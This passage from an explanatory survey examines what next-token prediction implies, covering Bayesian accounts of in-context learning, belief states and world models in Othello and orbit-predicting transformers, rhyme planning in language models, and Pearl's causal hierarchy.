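where the sum runs over the sources. For real text, a source might be a language, a genre, or an author who always gets apostrophes wrong.

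### Learning from examples in the prompt

On the coin text, an ideal predictor has an average loss of 1 bit on the first toss, 0.68 on the second and 0.59 on the third. The loss then falls toward 0.47, the entropy of a toss when the coin is known, even though the predictor's parameters don't change. Riechers and colleagues define in-context learning as this kind of fall in the loss, and argue that predicting well inevitably produces it when earlier tokens carry information about later ones. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on several artificial sources, and the losses converged to the curves they had calculated in advance.

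GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples may have the same explanation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 is most likely to continue with "Polish". On their account, a "concept" plays the role of the hidden coin. One example is the pattern of short biographies, where a nationality tends to follow a name. The examples in the prompt make one concept much more probable than the others.

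No normal biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the right concept if each example provides more evidence for it over every alternative than the unnatural joins between examples can provide against it. Under this condition, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model matches the training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those that generated the training text.

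They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. More examples didn't help when the training text came from a single concept. The networks also failed on prompts from five new concepts. In this setting, then, the network uses the examples to select a concept it has already learned, and can't learn a new one from them. The artificial text is very different from internet text, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops the Bayesian account for large language models.

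### Belief states

The hidden cause of a text can also change as the text goes on. In a hidden Markov model, a source moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each token. After two heads, the belief state for the coin text is (0.988, 0.012).

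In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside small transformers trained on such sources. One source had three hidden states and three tokens. They calculated the ideal belief state for each input, then fitted a linear function to predict these states from 64 numbers in the network's last layer. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the ideal beliefs for this source form a fractal. The beliefs predicted from the network formed nearly the same fractal. A function fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest, and when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle.

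A second source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a predictor still needs the first bit because it helps determine the third. The network kept such distinctions. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and matched those between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31).

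For recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward only a fixed number of values, an older theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep this information. Shai and colleagues say this is much less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens. They also didn't test whether their networks used the belief states to make predictions.

### Predicting a text and writing it

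The source with the random bits has five hidden states, but a perfect predictor of it has to distinguish 36 belief states. This is because the predictor has to work out which state the source is in. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, bases a much larger claim on this kind of asymmetry.

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the hash of an input is easy, but with a good hash function, recovering the input from its hash is practically impossible. Suppose a web page prints a hash and then the input that produced it. The writer only had to choose the input and compute its hash. A predictor gets the hash first, so to predict the input it would have to recover it from the hash.

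A page containing an input and its hash has the same entropy in either order. An input of 20 random letters has 94 bits of entropy, and the hash adds none because the input determines it. When the input comes first, a predictor that can compute the hash function achieves the minimum loss, 94 bits on the letters and none on the hash. When a 256-bit hash comes first, a predictor that can't break the function has a loss of about 256 bits on the hash, which looks random, and another 94 on the letters.

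Yudkowsky makes the same point about a list that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version of this. A program can quickly write "The prime factors of m are" followed by the factors, by picking the primes first and multiplying them to get m. If no efficient method can factor such products, as cryptographers assume, then for large enough numbers no efficient model that writes token by token can come close to matching the distribution of the program's text.

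Most text isn't like this, but Yudkowsky gives more ordinary cases. A good predictor of someone's speech has to foresee slips of the tongue, which the speaker can make without foreseeing them. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would have to predict how the experiment came out. Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human".

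Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to that phrase. One pointed out that the comparison depends on how well each task has to be done, because predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical person, but no model predicts it that well. Another complained that the post's title describes what GPTs are, while its arguments concern only the task they are trained on. In reply, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human ability. This narrower claim is correct, and it refutes the argument that a model trained to predict human text must stop at the level of the people who wrote it, but it doesn't tell us how capable any actual model will become.

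People are rather poor at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web and showed them the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each and still scored between 26% and 32%. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was the real one and how sure they were, and again did worse than small models.

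The comparison is a little unfair, since people don't normally read in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge, and that good predictors could still be poor at planning. The models of 2022 also wrote less coherently than the people they beat at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs probabilities for all of them, including details whose absence no reader would notice.

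Predicting some tokens depends on the kind of understanding that people value. Williamson takes a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry and hides one symbol. A reader who recognises a proof can guess that the symbol names a point, but has to know some geometry and follow the argument from the previous page to be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". This is persuasive for a system that reliably predicts such tokens, but a model can have a low average loss without predicting them reliably.

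### A theorem about longer stretches

Although training scores a model on one token at a time, Cao and Vempala prove that, for recurrent networks, a low loss leads to sensible sentences or calculations in a precise sense. Their theorem concerns tests that they call distinguishers. A distinguisher reads the beginning of a real document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 when the model wrote those k tokens and when they are the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents.

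The theorem holds for any window length k, any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and any limits on the distinguisher's size (ℓ) and running time. A developer who minimises the next-token loss at just two model sizes, the first chosen at random from a suitable range, has a probability of at least 0.9 of obtaining a recurrent network against which no recurrent-network distinguisher within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The model's size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, however long the documents are.

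For example, a distinguisher might output 1 when the k tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. If 3% of the real stretches contain one and ε is 0.01, between 2% and 4% of the model's stretches will too, since the guarantee is that the model matches the training text, including its mistakes.

The proof is by contradiction. If some distinguisher had an advantage of α, we could improve the model by making the continuations it flags a little less likely. Cao and Vempala show that this change lowers the loss by at least α²/4k and that a slightly larger network can make it. So if the best slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher within the limits can have an advantage above ε. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so a randomly chosen network size will usually meet this condition, without anyone having to know what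 the distinguishers are.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers, and it assumes that the developer finds the lowest possible loss at each size, which gradient descent may not do. It also leaves open how many documents training would take. The model's running time can grow exponentially with k, and Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. For example, a small program can check a list of prime factors by multiplying them, so a model that passes this test has to be able to factor. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that appear only over more than k tokens or that only a larger program could detect. Since every test starts from a real document, it also doesn't cover what happens after the model has written thousands of tokens of its own.

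### Trained models and the optimum

Trained models fall short of the optimum, and in artificial cases researchers can measure by how much. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a program pushed its internal activations in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text. An ideal observer with full access to the first model could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. A probe, a small predictor trained to read the direction out of the new model's activations, was right 57.7% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The probe could find only linear patterns, which may explain part of the gap between it and the ideal observer.

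Models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in what they can do. On the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a higher loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Rare tokens have very little effect on the average. If a model narrows the hidden symbol in Williamson's proof to five points but can't tell which is right, its loss on that token is 1.61 instead of nearly zero. If such tokens make up one in 10,000, this adds only 0.00016 to an average loss of about 2.56, even though it separates a model that can follow the proof from one that can't.

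A perfect predictor could compute the same predictions in more than one way. On the coin text, one program could apply Bayes' rule after every toss. Another could track d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, and output 0.1 + 0.8/(1 + 9^(−d)). For short texts, a stored table of answers would also work. Neural networks can differ in this way too. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose parameters were set by hand. It perfectly predicts the source with the random bits, but no linear function can read the belief states out of it. They therefore regard the linear belief states in their own networks as a discovery about the solutions that gradient descent finds.

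## Does accurate prediction make a network represent what produced the data?

A world model is a network's internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its data, which the network uses to make predictions. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a network has one, so researchers have looked inside networks trained on board games and planetary orbits, where they know what produced the data. Some of these networks represent the state and rules well, while others predict very accurately but break the rules when they extrapolate.

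### Reading, changing and retraining a network

As a network processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A probe trained on these activations tests whether they contain a particular fact, such as which of the two bent coins is in use. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, even though producing them takes no planning.

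A powerful probe, rather than the network, can also be what computes the fact from traces of the input, so researchers often compare the result with the same probe run on an untrained network. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

Researchers test whether a network uses a fact by changing its activations and watching the output. If rewriting "coin A" as "coin B" inside the network lowers its forecast of heads from 0.9 to 0.1, the forecast depends on that representation. Such an intervention can still miss a second route to the same output. It can also push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, where the network's behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works.

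Neither method shows whether the network would use the representation for a new task. To test that, researchers fine-tune the network, training it a little further on a few examples of the new task, and check its answers on other examples. The results are hard to interpret because fine-tuning changes the network. Poor answers may mean that the representation was never there, or only that the few examples were not enough to connect it to the new output.

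### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So to tell whether a move is legal, you need to know the discs' current colours, which depend on the whole game so far.

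In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as C4, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can move to. It was not given a description of the board or the fact that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction in new games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

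Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues checked for memorisation anyway. They trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on the network's training and not only on the probe.

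The interventions provided stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a disc and used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations, but not its parameters, until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, and counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit, because its predictions still fitted the original board, and 0.12 with it.

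They repeated the experiment with boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have memorised which moves tend to follow on such boards, because none appeared in its training games. The result is hard to explain unless the network computes legal moves from something that works like a board.

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with about 75% for black and white. Labelling discs this way suits the task, since the rules are the same for both players and the network only has to find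 moves for whoever is next. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear function can't compute colour from ownership and turn.

The better description also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They removed a disc the same way, with 0.02 errors.

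### A board built from local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. They compared the first layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so the network may be able to find legal moves from simpler cues. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves and that the board representation is part of only one of them.

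Othello-GPT seems to work out the current board by applying many small rules at once. It can't replay the game move by move in a single pass, as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, a single unit of the network, that earlier researchers had found. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron shifts the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. That is often right, but it is wrong if D4 is empty, so other parts of the network have to correct it.

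Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). They then turned off the neurons that the trees linked to one particular pattern that makes a square legal. Excluding the squares next to the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but since the move usually kept much of its probability, the network must have other ways to identify it.

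Othello-GPT has an accurate representation of the board, but its version of the rules is a large collection of overlapping special cases. Some people would reserve the term "world model" for something more compact. Still, these special cases gave the right moves on boards that no legal game could reach, which takes much more than repeating common sequences of moves.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

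In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

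They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a program that predicts no movement, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

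Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet. They used the orbits of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, to summarise its answers on five samples of solar systems. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

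| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the five formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that copies from the two most similar examples. The search found Newton's law from that method's answers in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search caused the wrong formulas.

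A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no one could work out that mass from the positions. One could object that the test therefore requires information the orbits don't contain, but Vafa and colleagues largely allowed for this. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. In the larger test, they revealed two force values from each orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out.

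They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may infer too much from the formulas, because the samples were random draws from the same test set. A search fitting erratic answers will return a different odd formula each time, whether or not the network contains anything like separate laws. The safer conclusion is that no simple law describes the network's answers.

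Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's orbit with ten of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training data certainly included Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. What a network does beyond its examples depends on its bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. They therefore fine-tune the network on many small made-up tasks and study how it extrapolates.

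For Othello, a program first gives every board a random label, 0 or 1. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to, and records the copy's outputs for other sequences. It does this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original network each time. If the network extrapolates from the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same output, and two that lead to different boards should often get different ones. This gives two scores:

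respecting state = P(same output | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same output | different boards)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always outputs 0 gives the same output for identical states but does not distinguish between different ones. They also applied the test to a simpler world, in which a token moves left or right along a line of five positions or stays put.

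| World and network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer without next-token training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but next-token training had not improved either score. The made-up tasks for the orbits were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. On these tasks, the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

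Vafa and colleagues then asked what the Othello networks were using, if not the board. Two different boards can have the same set of legal moves. On such pairs, the transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing state, compared with 0.63 on boards whose legal moves differed. The other four network designs they tried also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

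This result can be true even though the probes read almost every square correctly. The probes work best on the middle and later layers, while fine-tuning attaches the new task to the end of the network. At that point, a transformer may need only the set of legal moves, since it can use the earlier moves again when it makes its next prediction. The network could therefore represent the board even if fine-tuning on 100 examples more easily picks up other information.

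Another of Vafa and colleagues' own results supports this reading. They trained the networks to output whether black or white had more discs on the board. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the network useful information about the board.

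### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to the network's design, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Each bin is a separate token, represented by a list of numbers that starts out random. Before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

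Liu and colleagues tested how well Vafa's trained network represented positions by fitting a linear probe to its token lists. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such a blurred map of space. The R² measures the accuracy of this map, not how well the network represents forces.

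To see what makes a good map, they trained small networks on simple waves, with V bins and D training tokens. The error in the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

An equally good map with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Coarser bins reduce the amount of data needed but make the predictions less precise.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it with squared error, so it has no map to learn. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when such a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. A moderate amount of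 noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) worked best, and with it these networks predicted better than ones trained on bins.

Even then, the network didn't represent forces precisely. What made the difference was its context window, the number of past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this acceleration. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. Liu and colleagues probed both kinds of network for the force and for measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

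| Context window | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of objective, predicting the next position from earlier ones, can thus lead to either representation. The network with the long window had less precise forces but predicted more accurately over long stretches, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

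Liu and colleagues describe this as the difference between a curve fitter and a physicist. Every orbit in their training data is an ellipse, so the ellipse correctly describes that data. Predictions based on the force would differ from predictions based on the ellipse only if something changed, such as a passing star pulling the planet off course, and the data contained no such cases.

The reply also leaves some of the original question open. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, whereas the suns in Vafa's data varied tenfold in mass. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions aren't enough to predict the next one, so the short window might not work on Vafa's data. Their evidence that the network represents forces comes only from linear probes. They didn't edit the represented forces to see whether the predictions changed, and they didn't fine-tune the network to output forces,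 which is the test that the original network failed.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Nobody can write down the full state of whatever produces ordinary language, so researchers study narrower questions, such as whether a model that writes one token at a time represents words it has yet to write. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test on the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

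Patterns of activity for "rabbit" were already present before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Since the rest of the line changed to suit its new ending, the model had been using the planned word to choose the words before it.

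The same method showed the model combining facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, the model used one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for the last digit, which resembles Othello-GPT's separate rules. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined.

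Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme result into a definition of planning. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Turning off the features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

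These models planned much less when writing couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the rhyme affected the words before it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can be misleading. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme far better than a probe slightly later in the line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme and checked whether the ending changed. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did.

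Those two models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and copying the activations at that word changed the ending. The information at the line break seems to have almost no effect on their choice. In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, account for most of the transfer from the rhyming word to the line break. The estimate of 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other two models is clear. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds circuits in other models that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also reports that researchers can change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by adding a suitable pattern to the activations.

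Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models were trained further after next-token prediction, so we can't credit their planning to next-token training alone. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers without this further training. They measured how much information the activations on a prompt carried about the network's later choices. When the network generated sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens.

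The information in the activations didn't fall off in this way when the network had to list the steps of a path through a graph from a start to a goal. On short paths, the activations carried more information about the second step than the first, as they might if the network worked backwards from the goal. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When the network wrote one correct path, the activations on the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, which the network solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Like a probe, this measure shows what information is present, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test whether the network used it.

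## Can a model fitted to observations answer questions about causes?

Records of what happened usually can't show what would happen if someone intervened. Different causes can produce exactly the same records, so a model fitted only to passive measurements can't tell those causes apart. Language models have more information about causes because their training text includes reports of experiments and causal explanations. They can also run experiments when people give them the means, though current models do this with mixed success.

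### Pearl's three levels

In May 2018, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* quoted the computer scientist Judea Pearl as saying that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". Pearl had won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for methods that let programs reason with probabilities, and was about to publish a book on cause and effect. He said he was "very impressed" that curve fitting could solve so many problems, but objected that a program can label a picture "cat" or "tiger" without being able to predict what would happen if somebody acted. He thought the next step would be a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open questions.

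Pearl makes the argument behind the remark in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which sorts questions into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss too? |
| Intervention | Doing | What will happen to sales if we double the price? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | My headache went away after I took an aspirin. Would it have gone anyway? |

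We can't answer the question about price from past sales alone. The shop may have raised its prices only when a competitor had run out of stock and customers had nowhere else to go. According to Pearl, answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. He adds that a system that only "optimizes some property of the observed data" stays at the level of association, however sophisticated its training objective is.

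### Identical records, different causes

Suppose X and Y are each "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. In 100 typical records, both are "yes" in 40, both are "no" in 40, and they differ in 20.

One explanation is that X causes Y, where X is a fair coin toss and Y copies it 80% of the time. If someone forces X to be "yes", Y will be "yes" with probability 0.8. Another explanation is that Y is the coin toss and X copies it 80% of the time. Forcing X to be "yes" then has no effect on Y, which still comes up "yes" half the time. In Pearl's example of such a one-way relationship, a coming storm makes a barometer fall, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm.

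In Pearl's notation, P(Y = yes | X = yes) is 0.8 whether X causes Y or Y causes X. But P(Y = yes | do(X = yes)), the probability when someone sets X to yes, is 0.8 if X causes Y and 0.5 if Y causes X. Collecting more records doesn't show which is true. In both cases, a perfect predictor trained on the pairs as text has an average loss of 1 bit on the first value and 0.72 bits on the second.

The records narrow the answer a little. X was already "yes" in half of them, where forcing it would have changed nothing, and those cases contribute 0.4 to the probability that Y is "yes". In the other half X was "no", and the records don't show what Y would have been if X had been "yes". If a hidden factor affects both variables, that probability could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, so we can't tell whether forcing X would make Y more or less likely.

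An association can also have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented disease to which a quarter of people are resistant. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant people have. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. With the drug, every resistant patient lives and every other patient dies. The drug looks effective in the records because most of the patients who took it were resistant.

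If the records also showed who was resistant, an analyst could correct for this with a formula that Pearl gives:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Here z is a common cause of X and Y, and the sum runs over its possible values. The survival rate with the drug is 1 for resistant patients and 0 for the rest, so the formula gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25, which is correct. But the analyst has to know that resistance is the common cause to correct for, and the records don't contain that fact.

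Experiments have a similar limit at the third level. If half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a trial survive, the treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial's results fit both cases.

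### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. They describe a system by a structural causal model, a set of rules that determine each variable from other variables and chance. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every such model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because every model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

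The theorem holds for any amount of data and computing power, so it seems to rule out getting causal knowledge by building bigger models. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) applies this kind of argument to language models, and argues that they can learn only the factual part of all the possible outcomes because they train only on what happened.

However, Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem is not a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Observations combined with assumptions about causes are often sufficient to answer causal questions, as the formula for the drug shows. The question for language models is whether they have anything besides observations to use.

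### Experiments described in text

If a language model's training text consisted only of pairs such as "yes yes" and "no no", the theorem would apply to it directly. But the text could also include laboratory reports, such as "We set X to yes 100 times, and Y was yes 81 times." The count of yes for Y will be close to 80 if X causes Y, and close to 50 if Y causes X, so a model has to learn the result of the intervention to predict the reports well. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reports contain information from the second level, even though the model only reads them.

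Text contains information about the third level too. In civil cases, for example, courts have to decide whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action, and they publish their reasons.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Their example is the well-known correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per person. A table of these figures doesn't show whether handing out free chocolate would produce more laureates. But a text might state that wealth drives both and that chocolate has no effect on the prizes, and anyone who has read it can answer the question correctly.

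Zečević and colleagues still conclude that language models "cannot be causal". They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it lowered the loss. They argue that working out from measurements that air gets colder with altitude might count as understanding, but reading it on Wikipedia does not.

By that standard, most people don't understand most of what they know about causes, since few of them have tested whether smoking causes cancer. Where a fact came from also doesn't settle what someone can do with it. Zečević and colleagues are right, though, that a model learning from causal statements will learn false ones as well as true ones.

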